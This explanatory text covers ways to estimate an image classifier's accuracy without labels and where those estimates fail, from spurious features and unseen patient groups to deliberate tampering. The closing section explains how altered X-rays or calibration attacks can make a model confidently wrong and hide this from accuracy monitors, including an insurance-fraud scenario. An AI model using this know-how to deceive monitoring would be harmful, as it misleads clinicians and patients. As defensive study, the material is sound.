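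Hospital B comes in two versions. In one, the mark matches the label in only 10% of cases and nothing else changes. In the other, B's patients also come in earlier in their illness, so the signs are fainter and u runs only from 0.1 to 0.3. For simplicity, the real feature weakens equally in both classes. The last row of the table gives the agreement with a second model whose weights are 10 and 3.5.

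| | Hospital A | Mark reversed | Mark reversed, signs fainter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 98.5% | 73% | 10% |
| ATC | 98.5% | 73% | 77.5% |
| AC | 99.3% | 88% | 88% |
| DoC | 98.5% | 87% | 87% |
| Agreement with second model | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% |

ATC is exactly right when only the mark reverses, because all the errors and all the images below the threshold are conflicting ones. Going from 5% to 90% conflicting images multiplies both shares by 18, so they stay equal and rise to 27% of all images. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds for any match rate and any classifier with a positive weight on the real feature. In their simulations, ATC tracked the true accuracy as the match rate varied, while AC, DoC and the disagreement estimate did not.

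If the signs also become so faint that all the conflicting images score between −3 and −1, the classifier gets every one of them wrong, but only a quarter fall below the threshold. ATC counts the other three quarters as correct, and there are no longer any correct predictions below the threshold to offset these errors. Garg and colleagues note that shrinking the real feature's range leads ATC to overestimate accuracy. In this example, a moderate shrinkage causes no overestimate. With u between 0.1 and 0.7, half of the conflicting images are wrong and half are below the threshold. The overestimate begins only when the top of the range drops below 0.55. It would also be small if the mark still matched the sign in 95% of images. Even with faint signs, the true accuracy would then be 95% and ATC would give 98.75%.

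AC barely changes between the two versions of B, although accuracy falls from 73% to 10%. Mean confidence on the conflicting images is about 87% in both. The disagreement estimate changes in the wrong direction. The second model errs when u is below 0.35, so the two models differ only on conflicting images with u between 0.35 and 0.4. When the signs are faint, no conflicting images fall in that range, and the models make exactly the same mistakes.

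ATC also depends on conflicting images in the source, because only they determine the threshold. For a source with n labelled images and match rate p, Garg and colleagues prove that ATC's error is at most √(ln(8/δ)/(n(1 − p))) with probability at least 1 − δ, provided n is large enough. With 10,000 images and a 95% match rate, this bound is 10 percentage points at 95% probability. The actual error may be much smaller, but the guarantee weakens as conflicting images get rarer. If the mark always matched at A, any confidence threshold up to 0.993 would fit A's data perfectly. After a reversal of the mark, ATC's estimate would then be anywhere from 28% to 100%, depending on which threshold B chose.

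### What experiments have measured

Few studies have tested the estimators on data with a known spurious feature. Garg and colleagues' own benchmark contains one such case, a task in which the classifier sorts online comments into toxic and harmless. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) treats mentions of demographic groups, such as a religion or a gender, as the spurious features in this kind of task. When the estimators were tested on comments that mentioned a given group, or on comments that did not, ATC was off by 7.1 points on average, AC and DoC by 11, and the disagreement estimate by 16.7. On the benchmark's three other collections of real-world shifts, ATC was off by between 1.6 and 4.6 points. These averages don't show how many of the estimates were too high.

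Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, note that earlier work on accuracy estimation rarely covered the standard spurious-feature datasets, so a good published average may not reflect how a method handles this kind of failure. Their benchmark of ten methods includes three of these datasets: Waterbirds, bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds; CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender; and CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. The target in each is the group on which classifiers are known to do worst, such as blond men in CelebA. Across all 29 targets, the methods did well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts. However, the benchmark's main measure is how well a method's scores rank different models by accuracy, not how far off its estimates are.

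Ming, Yin and Li (2021) provide more evidence on confidence itself in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained networks on data with spurious features, then tested them on images that belonged to none of the classes. Some of these images contained the spurious feature, such as landscapes without a bird, and others were unrelated to the training data, such as photographs of house numbers. They set a confidence threshold that 95% of source images passed and counted how many of the images from outside the classes also passed.

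| Training data | Foreign images with the spurious feature that passed | Unrelated images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75% | 48% |
| CelebA (grey hair) | 84% | 23% |
| Coloured digits | 43% | 3% |

The networks classified 93.9% of the birdless water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the birdless land scenes as landbirds, so the background alone was often enough for a confident prediction. A score based on the network's internal features let through fewer than 1% of the unrelated images in the Waterbirds test, but 69% of the landscapes. Ming and colleagues also report that detection gets worse as the spurious correlation in the training data gets stronger. On Waterbirds, with another score computed from the outputs, the share of landscapes that passed rose from 60% to 74% as the match rate went from 50% to 90%. Results varied by 12 or 13 points between training runs, so this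 rise is uncertain. The pass rates can't be converted into errors of an accuracy estimate, because none of these images has a correct class.

Good calibration on source data does not show whether a model relies on a feature that has stopped working on the target data. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) reports that a standard Waterbirds classifier had an accuracy of 96.8% and a calibration error of only 3.4 points on data with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as in training.

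Agreement among many networks can fail in the same way. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained ten copies of a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and averaged their predicted probabilities for each test image. The copies confidently agreed on the wrong class for some images, such as planes photographed over the sea, which resembled the ships in the training data. An accuracy estimate based on disagreement would count these predictions as correct.

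### When the model still signals doubt

Şimşek and colleagues also found that images like these were a minority. Most of the accuracy lost on newer photographs of the same ten classes came from images on which the copies were uncertain. The uncertain images often had backgrounds or colours that the training data associated with several classes. Average uncertainty was lowest on the original test set, where accuracy was 83%, and highest on the set where accuracy was 57%.

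A reasonable objection to the worry about spurious features is that a classifier that also uses the real feature receives contradictory evidence when the two conflict, so its score shrinks and its confidence falls. In the worked example, mean confidence is 99.9% on images where the two features match and 87% on images where they conflict. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) uses this effect on Waterbirds and CelebA to identify groups of data on which the model is uncertain, then retrains the model to do better on the groups that break the spurious correlation.

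*Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses confidence to choose between models, only some of which rely on spurious features. Without using target labels, the method sorts the target inputs into clusters of about 50 and gives each cluster to the model with the highest mean confidence on it. The paper measures regret, which is the performance lost by not using the best model for each group. On four datasets with spurious correlations, the method had 2–5% lower average regret than using a single model or combining the models in other ways.

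But choosing between models only requires confidence to be higher for the better model, while an accuracy estimate also requires the level of confidence to be right. When the mark reverses in the worked example, AC falls by 11 points but accuracy falls by 25.5. The method also assumes that the target contains the same groups as the source in new proportions, and that the inputs within each group look the same as before. ATC is exact in the two-feature model under the same assumption, which the fainter signs violate.

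The doubt disappears if the classifier keeps its weight of 4 on the mark but gives the real feature no weight. Every score is then +4 or −4, and the confidence is 98% on every image. Accuracy falls from 95% at A to 10% after the reversal, while the AC estimate stays at 98% and the DoC estimate at 95%. ATC cannot fit a threshold because all the confidences are the same. The network that learned digits and ignored photographs was close to this case.

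Falling confidence on conflicting images is useful evidence if the classifier has learned the real feature, if the source contains enough conflicting images to show how the classifier behaves on them, and if the real feature is as strong in the target as in the source. B can test the first two conditions on A's labelled data.

### Altering the suspected feature

The most direct test is to change the suspected feature and nothing else. Hospital B would erase the mark from marked images, add it to unmarked ones, and run the classifier again. In the worked example, doing this to A's labelled images lowers the accuracy from 98.5% to 71.5%. This shows that the classifier relies on the mark, even before B has classified any patients.

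*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal reason for testing in this way. It concerns models that predict which algorithm will solve a problem best. Let h be the model's prediction, y the correct value and h̄ the prediction averaged over the possible values of the spurious feature. If the spurious feature carries no further information about y in deployment, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

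E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The second part comes entirely from reliance on the spurious feature. We can test for this reliance by changing the input while keeping the real information and the correct answer the same. If the prediction changes, nothing else can explain it.

Counting changed predictions requires no labels, so B can also run the test on its own images. In the worked example, switching the mark changes the prediction whenever u is below 0.4. This happens for 30% of images at A. At B, it happens for 30% if only the mark has reversed and for 100% if the signs are also fainter. The test can therefore distinguish the two versions of B, which AC and DoC can't do. All errors in this example are on images whose prediction would change, so accuracy must be at least 70% in the first version, but the test guarantees no minimum above zero in the second. A real classifier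 also makes mistakes unrelated to the mark, which lower the minimum accuracy.

The edit itself can change the network's predictions, for example by leaving a smudge where the mark used to be. B should therefore make the same edit on a part of the image without a mark and see whether predictions change there too. Some features are also hard to alter separately. For example, changing the apparent sex of a patient in a chest X-ray would change much of the image.

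Image generators can get around this problem. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, and used a captioning model to remove pictures that didn't show a dog. In the training data, each breed mostly appeared against one background. In the easiest test, each breed appeared only against a background that had been paired with another breed in training, and a standard network got 72% right. In the hardest, two pairs of breeds swapped backgrounds, and accuracy was 47%. Generated pictures may differ from real ones in other ways, so B should first check that the classifier does well on generated images in which the mark and the label match.

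A quicker variant is to show the classifier only the suspected feature, as Ming and colleagues did with their birdless landscapes. If it predicts pneumonia with high confidence for a blank image with a mark in the corner, the mark alone is enough to trigger the prediction.

### Testing on cases where feature and label conflict

Instead of editing images, B can ask A for labelled cases in which the mark already conflicts with the label. In the worked example the classifier is right on 70% of these and on 100% of the matching ones, so its accuracy at a match rate r is

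70% + 30% × r

This gives an accuracy of 73% when the match rate r is 10%, and never less than 70%. B usually doesn't know r, because it can see how many of its images have a mark but not how many of those show pneumonia. The 70% lower limit doesn't depend on r. However, both figures assume that conflicting images at B are no harder than those at A. If the signs are fainter at B, the formula still gives 73% even though the true accuracy is 10%.

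Conflicting cases can be very rare. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* reports that the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds include only 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) counts 1,387 blond men among CelebA's 162,770 training images and 180 in its test set. If measured accuracy is 70%, the 95% margin of error is about ±12 points with 56 images and about ±7 with 180. The images must also come from outside the training set, because a network may have memorised the exceptions it was trained on.

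As *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) describes, the validation and test sets of Waterbirds divide each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, which gives researchers plenty of conflicting cases. Hospital A's held-out data would have the same 95% match rate as its training data, so the hospital would have to search its archive for exceptions. It should report accuracy separately for clear images with the marker and pneumonia images without it, because a combined figure can hide poor accuracy on one group.

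### When the feature is unknown

Both tests require someone to suspect the mark. If nobody does, B can start from the classifier's mistakes. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) takes labelled inputs of different classes that the model assigns to the same class, and trains a detector to find what they have in common. If clear X-rays misclassified as pneumonia share some property with true pneumonia cases, that property may be a shortcut. It could also be a harmless resemblance between the lungs, so a radiologist would still have to look at the images.

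*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes a method for finding an unknown bias without labels and tests it on coloured digits, Waterbirds and CelebA, all with a 95% match rate in training. Only the digits include test data in which the spurious correlation is absent or has changed. The Waterbirds and CelebA photographs examined had the same bias as the training data, so it is unclear how well the method would work on photographs from a hospital like B, where the correlation no longer holds.

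B could also adapt the test that Shi and colleagues used, if it can obtain a small labelled set in which the suspected association is absent. It would keep the network's internal features, train a new final layer on this set and measure accuracy on further cases. In their test, the new layer raised accuracy on the photographs by about 29 to 35 points for networks trained without labels, so these networks had learned the real feature but their old final layer had not made full use of it. For the ordinary network, the gain was under one point. A gain that small for B's classifier would mean that it needs retraining and that its confidence can't be expected to reflect the signs in the lungs.

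Finding one shortcut doesn't rule out others. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that its measure of how easily a network learns a shortcut can miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one. In one experiment, the missed shortcut affected the test predictions more than the detected one. If B removes the mark and the classifier's accuracy on A's images doesn't fall, B has ruled out the mark, but not the type of scanner, the patient's position or anything else that was correlated with pneumonia at A.

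## Checking for groups the model has not seen

A classifier that doesn't rely on shortcuts can still do badly on a group of patients that was rare or missing in its training data. A subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of groups between source and target. If the source contains every group and only the proportions differ, hospital B can calculate the classifier's accuracy on its own patients from A's labelled images, provided it knows which group each patient belongs to. If a group is missing from the source, A's images contain no evidence of how well the classifier does on that group.

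*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets. The methods improved accuracy on the worst group when the shift involved spurious features or unequal class sizes, but not when groups were missing from the training data.

### Known groups in new proportions

Suppose A's classifier is right on 92% of patients under 65 and on 82% of older ones. At A, 80% of patients are under 65, which gives the overall accuracy of 90%. At B only 40% are. If each age group at B resembles the same age group at A, B's accuracy is

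0.4 × 92% + 0.6 × 82% = 86%

B can read the ages from its records, so all it needs from A is one accuracy per age group.

When the groups are the classes themselves, B can't look them up, but it can infer their shares. In the earlier label-shift example, the classifier detects 74% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 6% of clear X-rays. If a share π of B's patients has pneumonia, the share of X-rays that the classifier flags is

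q = 0.74π + 0.06(1 − π)

If it flags 40%, then π is 50%, and the accuracy is 84%. Garg and colleagues also describe an alternative that chooses the class proportions under which the target inputs are most likely. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives theoretical support for the robustness that others had observed in this likelihood method. The method models the target as a mixture of the source's classes in new proportions, so it can't account for a kind of image that the source lacks. The equation for q has the same limitation, and it still gives a pneumonia rate of 50% if B's extra flags come from children with clear lungs.

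Reweighting also fails when the recorded group is wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* tests this on a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. It measures performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of leaving users that the model finds with the share of users it flags who do leave. When the researchers increased the number of inactive users, reweighting estimated the F1 score to within 0.01, while assuming no change was off by 0.12. They then imitated a database fault by setting the recorded activity of half the users to zero. Reweighting was off by 0.16 in this test, and assuming no change by 0.09, because many users who looked inactive were still active. B should therefore check that its records mean the same thing as A's before reweighting.

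### Groups absent from the source

Suppose B also has a children's ward, while A treats only adults. The weight for children is then undefined, because it would be their share at B divided by their share at A, which is zero.

A formula from Yang and colleagues shows what this means for the classifier's confidence. They split an input into core features, which indicate the class, and other attributes a, such as age. The probability of class y is then a product of three factors:

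P(y|x) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] × [P(a|y, core) / P(a|core)] × P(y)

If an attribute never occurs in training, both probabilities in the middle factor are zero there, so the training data don't constrain their ratio. The classifier still produces a confidence for a child's X-ray, but we can't tell from A's data whether that confidence is too high.

Garg and colleagues measured the consequences in 2022 with BREEDS, four datasets built from the ImageNet photograph collection. The classes are broad categories, and the subtypes within each class differ between training and test. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. They also tested on new images of the familiar subtypes. They applied the same shifts, mostly artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, to both sets of test images, so the difference in estimation error comes mainly from the subtypes.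 The table gives the MAE in points, first for familiar and then for new subtypes.

| Dataset | ATC (entropy version) | AC | Disagreement estimate | Reweighting by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 4.2 → 11.4 | 10.5 → 26.1 | 9.9 → 23.5 | 11.1 → 27.0 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 29.9 | 16.6 → 29.6 | 17.2 → 31.5 |
| Entity-13 | 4.2 → 6.6 | 10.9 → 21.6 | 10.7 → 20.6 | 11.1 → 22.0 |
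| Entity-30 | 7.6 → 10.6 | 14.3 → 26.3 | 12.9 → 23.2 | 14.5 → 26.9 |

Every method got worse on every dataset. ATC remained the best, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions. The method in the last column sorts labelled source images by confidence and reweights them to match the target's confidences. Reweighting can't correct for new subtypes, because an image of an unfamiliar breed can have the same confidence as one of a familiar breed but a lower chance of being classified correctly.

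The MAE doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, but these four datasets supplied many of the shifts in Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison, where most estimates were too high. Garg and colleagues trained these networks from scratch, so the new subtypes really were new to them. A network pretrained on a large collection may already have seen the "missing" group, so these figures could overstate the error in estimating its accuracy.

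They also tried to repair DoC by fitting a straight line from its estimate to the true accuracy, using labelled images of familiar subtypes under various shifts, and then applying that line to the new subtypes. On Living-17 this reduced DoC's error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC (here the version that uses confidence) was off by only 10.2 without such a fit. The fitted DoC was also slightly less accurate than ATC on the two Entity datasets. On Nonliving-26 it was about a point more accurate than ATC, but still off by 18 points.

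The fit helps but doesn't transfer fully, because it captures how accuracy and confidence fall together when familiar objects become blurred or noisy. Sharp photographs of an unfamiliar breed can lower accuracy more than confidence. When Garg and colleagues plotted DoC's estimates against true accuracy, the familiar and new subtypes followed clearly different lines. If B added noise to A's X-rays and fitted a line to the results, it would learn how the classifier handles poor images of adults, but little about how it handles good images of children.

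### What an overall estimate hides

An estimate can be accurate for the target as a whole and badly wrong for one group. Take a third hospital, C, where adults make up 90% of patients and the classifier is right on 96% of them. It is right on only 50% of the children. The overall accuracy is

0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 50% = 91.4%

An estimate of 92% would be 0.6 points too high, which is excellent by the usual measure. But if C's doctors took 92% as the accuracy for children, they would overestimate it by 42 points.

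Groups the model has seen can cause the same problem. Garg and colleagues built 18 target sets from CivilComments, the toxic-comment task described earlier, by selecting comments according to whether they mention one of eight groups: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black or white. The training data include all eight, yet ATC's average error was 7.1 points, compared with 1.6 on Amazon reviews from new reviewers, where the target was not restricted to particular groups. The tasks also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the groups. On the comments, reweighting by confidence had an error of 10.8 points, little better than AC's 11.0. This method doesn't use information about which groups a comment mentions, so the result doesn't show how well the group reweighting that B used for its age groups would work here.

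### Why source and target accuracy can follow a curve

Unequal groups can also mislead agreement-on-the-line, which estimates accuracy from a straight line through many models. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *On the nonlinear correlation of ML performance between data subpopulations*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets. In the basic set-up, the source is 90% majority group and 10% minority group, and the target is half of each. If a model's accuracy is m on the majority and g on the minority, then

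source accuracy = 0.9m + 0.1g

target accuracy = 0.5m + 0.5g

If g rose in a straight line with m from one model to the next, source and target accuracy would lie on a straight line too. Liang and colleagues found that g follows a curve instead, which they call a "moon shape". Three invented models show the effect:

| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
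|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 77.0% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 45% | 85.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 98% | 70% | 95.2% | 84.0% |

A straight line through models 1 and 3 predicts a target accuracy of 73.9% for model 2, which is 6.4 points too high. Model 2 is more accurate than model 1 on the majority but less accurate on the minority. Liang and colleagues observed such reversals among real models when the data contained spurious correlations, so choosing the model with the higher source accuracy can reduce accuracy on the minority.

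Liang and colleagues found that the relation curves more as spurious correlations get stronger. Their controlled experiment fixed the number of images and the size of each group, and varied only how strongly a spurious feature went with the label. In datasets where the minority was rare but there was no spurious correlation, the points fell on a line after the probit transform, and agreement between models matched their accuracy almost perfectly. With spurious correlations, the relation stayed curved even after the transform, and the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so estimates based on agreement were too high. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the models picking up the same spurious feature and therefore making similar mistakes.

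A bend of this kind would be visible in B's agreement plot. But these experiments cover groups that the models had seen in training. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work that found straight lines for new subtypes, so a straight line does not show that the source contained every group.

### Estimates for each class

Most of the estimators use a single temperature or threshold for all classes. Networks trained mainly on clear X-rays tend to be overconfident when they predict "clear" and underconfident when they predict "pneumonia". A single setting can make these errors cancel on the source data, but they stop cancelling when the class mix changes.

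Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, fit a separate setting for each predicted class. For ATC, that setting is the threshold. If 80% of A's pneumonia predictions are right, the pneumonia threshold is the confidence that 80% of those predictions exceed. Their tool, MOVAL, also fits per-class settings for DoC and temperature scaling, and can average several of the resulting estimates.

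One of their tests resembles B's situation. They trained a network to sort skin lesions into seven classes using one collection, then applied it to seven collections from other institutions. AC without temperature scaling was off by 20.8 points on average, ATC by 8.3, class-specific ATC by 6.0 and the averaged estimate by 3.9. The researchers chose a different combination of methods for each task, so a new user may get less accurate estimates.

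Separate settings for each class help most when classes that were rare in the source become common in the target. The researchers trained a network on ten classes of very unequal size and tested it on only the two rarest. The class-specific methods reduced the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7, a larger improvement than in the main tests, but the error is still far too large for the estimate to be useful.

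### Sensitivity and precision

Accuracy is often the wrong measure for a hospital. Sensitivity is the share of real pneumonia cases that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its pneumonia predictions that are right. Both can be estimated by adding up probabilities. Suppose the classifier flags 20 of 100 X-rays, with an average pneumonia probability of 0.9, and passes the other 80 as clear, with an average pneumonia probability of 0.05. The expected number of cases is 18 among the flagged X-rays and 4 among the rest. The estimates are then

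precision = 18/20 = 90%

sensitivity = 18/(18 + 4) = 82%

accuracy = (18 + 76)/100 = 94%

Now suppose the classifier actually missed 12 cases instead of 4. The true accuracy is then 86%, so the accuracy estimate was 8 points too high. The true sensitivity is 18/30, or 60%, which is 22 points below its estimate. Errors on a small class affect sensitivity much more than accuracy.

The measured errors follow this pattern. Across the three classification tasks in the MOVAL study, the average errors in points were:

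| Measure | One setting for all classes | Separate settings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Sensitivity | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision | 31.2 | 27.0 |
| F1 score | 21.3 | 14.0 |

Results were much better for outlining organs and lesions in MRI scans, where the network classifies every pixel. With separate settings, sensitivity estimates were off by an average of 4.3 points on heart scans and 5.8 on brain and prostate scans. Sensitivity estimates may therefore be usable for some kinds of task but not others. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise treating precision estimates as rough guides when the class mix has changed or the disease is very rare, and confirming them on a modest labelled sample.

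They also say the tool is meant for changes in scanner, protocol or site. The labels must mean the same thing in both places, and the patients should come from similar regions and demographic groups. B's children's ward does not meet these conditions, so using separate settings for each class does not solve the problem of a missing group.

Another medical study, *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026), addresses the easier task of ranking six pretrained chest X-ray models without target labels, under three shifts between hospitals. The rank correlation with true performance reached 0.943, which for six models means that two neighbours in the ranking were swapped. Such a ranking may help B choose a model, but the best of the six can still be inadequate for B's patients. The paper describes estimating performance on unlabelled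 data as an open problem.

### Estimating group by group

B can put these results together as follows:

1. List the groups that might matter, such as age bands, wards and scanner types, and assign each X-ray to a group from the records, not from the classifier's output.
2. Count A's labelled images and B's unlabelled ones in each group, and within each predicted class.
3. Estimate accuracy separately wherever both counts reach a minimum set in advance, using settings fitted on A's images of that group.
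4. Mark all other inputs as unestimated, including those that fit no group.

The minimum matters because a small group gives an unreliable starting point. With 60 labelled images and a measured accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 points, and with 400 it is about ±3. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues found that about 60 labelled images per class were enough for stable results, but stability in their experiments doesn't remove this margin. A formal guarantee needs far more data. For ATC applied to new data from the source itself, with no shift at all, Garg and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

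2√(ln(4/δ)/(2n))

At 95% probability, the bound on the error is 38 points for n = 60 and still 9 points for n = 1,000. This is a worst case, and the usual error is smaller. At least a few hundred labelled images per group is a reasonable compromise, though no study here establishes a universal minimum.

Even very large collections can fall short of that minimum once they are divided into groups. In the version of the chest X-ray set CheXpert that Yang and colleagues used, the smallest combination of patient group and diagnosis has 506 of the 167,093 training images. B would need held-out images for fitting, and there are even fewer of those. B could merge similar groups to reach the minimum, but merging children with young adults would hide the group it is meant to protect.

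Checking records also won't find a group that nobody thought to record. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues suggest reviewing the cases by hand if several confidence scores give very different accuracy estimates, since the shift may then be more severe than a change of scanner. Similar estimates are less informative because confidence scores tend to be wrong together.

Adults now make up 90% of hospital B's patients, in the same age proportions as before, and the model's estimated accuracy on them is 86%. There is no estimate for children, so accuracy on them could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the estimate for adults is right, B's overall accuracy is between 77.4% and 87.4%. Labelling some of the children's X-rays would narrow that range, but collecting more unlabelled ones would not.

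## When inputs may have been tampered with

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. At hospital B, someone might alter an X-ray to support a false insurance claim, so that it looks normal to a radiologist but the classifier mislabels it. Such changes undermine accuracy estimates because they can make the classifier both wrong and more confident.

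### How one change causes both the error and the confidence

Consider a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values. It predicts pneumonia if the score is positive and "clear" if it is negative. Changing one pixel by a tiny amount ε hardly affects the score. But someone who knows the weights can lower every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raise every pixel with a negative weight by ε, so that all the changes push the score down. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score falls by

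ε × m × n

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) describes this account, which other researchers proposed in 2015. Suppose an X-ray has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, the weights have an average size of 0.05, and the score is +2, a correct pneumonia prediction with 88% confidence. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 5, to −3, and the classifier now predicts "clear" with 95% confidence. Changes of 0.02 reduce the score to −8 and raise the confidence in "clear" to 99.97%. If the changes of 0.01 had random signs, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05.

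The score passes through zero, where confidence is 50%, as it moves from +2 to −8. An alteration just large enough to cause an error therefore leaves the classifier's confidence near 50%, while a larger one in the same direction makes it highly confident in the wrong answer.

Close to any given image, a deep network's scores change almost linearly with the pixels, even though the network as a whole isn't linear. The gradient, the rate at which a score changes with each pixel, then acts like the weights in a linear model. Galloway and colleagues point out that this linear behaviour can't fully explain adversarial examples, because a network's ordinary scores also grow with the number of pixels. The cause of adversarial examples remains disputed, but experiments can measure their effect on confidence directly.

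Following the gradient can even make a network confident about an image that contains nothing recognisable. Galloway and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it towards each CIFAR-10 class in turn. Three networks classified the results with 100% confidence, although two of them had been trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust.

### A stress test of the estimators

In 2022, Yu and colleagues tested accuracy estimators against such attacks. For each estimator, they used CIFAR-10 photographs with ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, to fit a line predicting the true error from the estimator's score. They then altered every test image to make the network misclassify it, limiting how far each pixel could change. This limit, or budget, is presumably in the usual unit of 1/255 of the brightness range, so the largest budget, 8, allows a change of about 3%. The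 table gives the true and predicted error rates in per cent.

| Budget | True error | AC | ATC | Disagreement estimate | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 19.3 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 67.0 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| 0.75 | 87.4 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 24.6 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 96.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 18.4 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 99.9 | −6.2 | −2.2 | −0.3 | 26.4 |
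| 8 | 100.0 | −6.5 | −2.4 | below 0 | 28.1 |

The predicted errors are negative because the fitted lines continue below zero. At a budget of 2, the network was more confident on images it almost always misclassified than on the unaltered photographs. Unfitted AC cannot predict a negative error, but it would still underestimate the error because it equates high confidence with high accuracy.

AC and ATC responded to the weakest attack, when many images were probably still close to the boundary between classes. As the attacks grew stronger, their predicted error fell while the true error rose. When the budget increased from 0.25 to 1, AC's estimated accuracy rose from about 81% to 100%, while the true accuracy fell from 69% to 4%.

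Projection Norm, which retrains a network on the classifier's own predictions and measures how far its parameters move, gave the best estimates under strong attacks. But it never predicted an error above 32%, and when the classifier got every prediction wrong, it still estimated 72% accuracy. Against the weakest attack it was the worst of the four methods, predicting an error of 7.2% when the true error was 31.4%. Averaged over all attack budgets, its root mean square error was about 66 points, compared with 91 for ATC and 94 for AC. It was the only method to give some warning of a strong attack, but its accuracy estimates were far too high to use.

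Yu and colleagues used this attack only to make the network misclassify the images, and the estimates failed as a side effect. They did not test an attack that also targeted Projection Norm.

### A batch with one altered image in ten

An attacker rarely controls every input, so a mixed batch is more realistic. Suppose the classifier's accuracy and mean confidence are both 95% on unaltered X-rays, at A and at B alike. Someone alters 10% of B's images, and the classifier gets all of these wrong with 99% confidence. Then

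true accuracy = 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%

AC = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 99% = 95.4%

DoC also gives 95.4%, because mean confidence is 0.4 points higher than on the source data. ATC gives 95.5% if all the altered images are above its threshold. All three estimates are about 10 points too high. In general, if a share a of the batch is altered in this way and the classifier's confidence on those images is c, AC's overestimate grows by a × c, which is almost a.

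AC rises by only 0.4 points. If confidence varies between images with a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean confidence of 1,000 images varies by about 0.3 points through chance alone. B would have little reason to investigate, especially as the change looks like an improvement.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing any predicted class. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) did this to several image classifiers in *Calibration Attacks*. On CIFAR-100, one network had 88.1% accuracy and 91.6% mean confidence. One attack raised the mean confidence to 99.6% and another lowered it to 46.5%, with no change in accuracy.

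The study didn't test accuracy estimators, but AC's estimate is the mean confidence, so it would go from 91.6% on the unaltered images to 99.6% or 46.5%, depending on the alteration. With the unaltered images as the source, DoC would estimate 96.1% or 43.0%.

Raising a good classifier's confidence adds only a few points to the estimate. The effect is much larger when the classifier is already failing, as Obadinma and colleagues note for calibration. Suppose B's classifier is right on only 60% of its X-rays, and someone who wants the hospital to keep using it raises its mean confidence to 99%. AC is then 39 points too high, although the attacker has caused no new errors. Someone with the opposite motive could lower a good classifier's confidence to get it withdrawn.

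The attacker doesn't need the correct labels for either attack, because both use only the class that the model already predicts. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) makes this point about attacks that increase uncertainty, and gives the example of a system that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's clinical data are sufficient for a diagnosis.

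An attacker who knows the right answers can make a network more confident in its wrong predictions and less confident in its right ones. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed this on ImageNet. After one such attack, the network's overall accuracy was still about 78%, but the 20% of predictions it was most confident in were nearly all wrong.

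This kind of attack can leave AC unchanged. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of inputs, with confidence 0.9 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. AC is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. If the attacker changes the confidence to 0.8 when the classifier is right and 0.9 when it is wrong, AC is still 82% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 90%). ATC with a threshold of 0.7 rises from 80% to 100%, because every prediction is now above the threshold. AC remains close to the true accuracy, but if B sends its least confident cases to a radiologist, it will send cases the classifier got right and keep the ones it got wrong.

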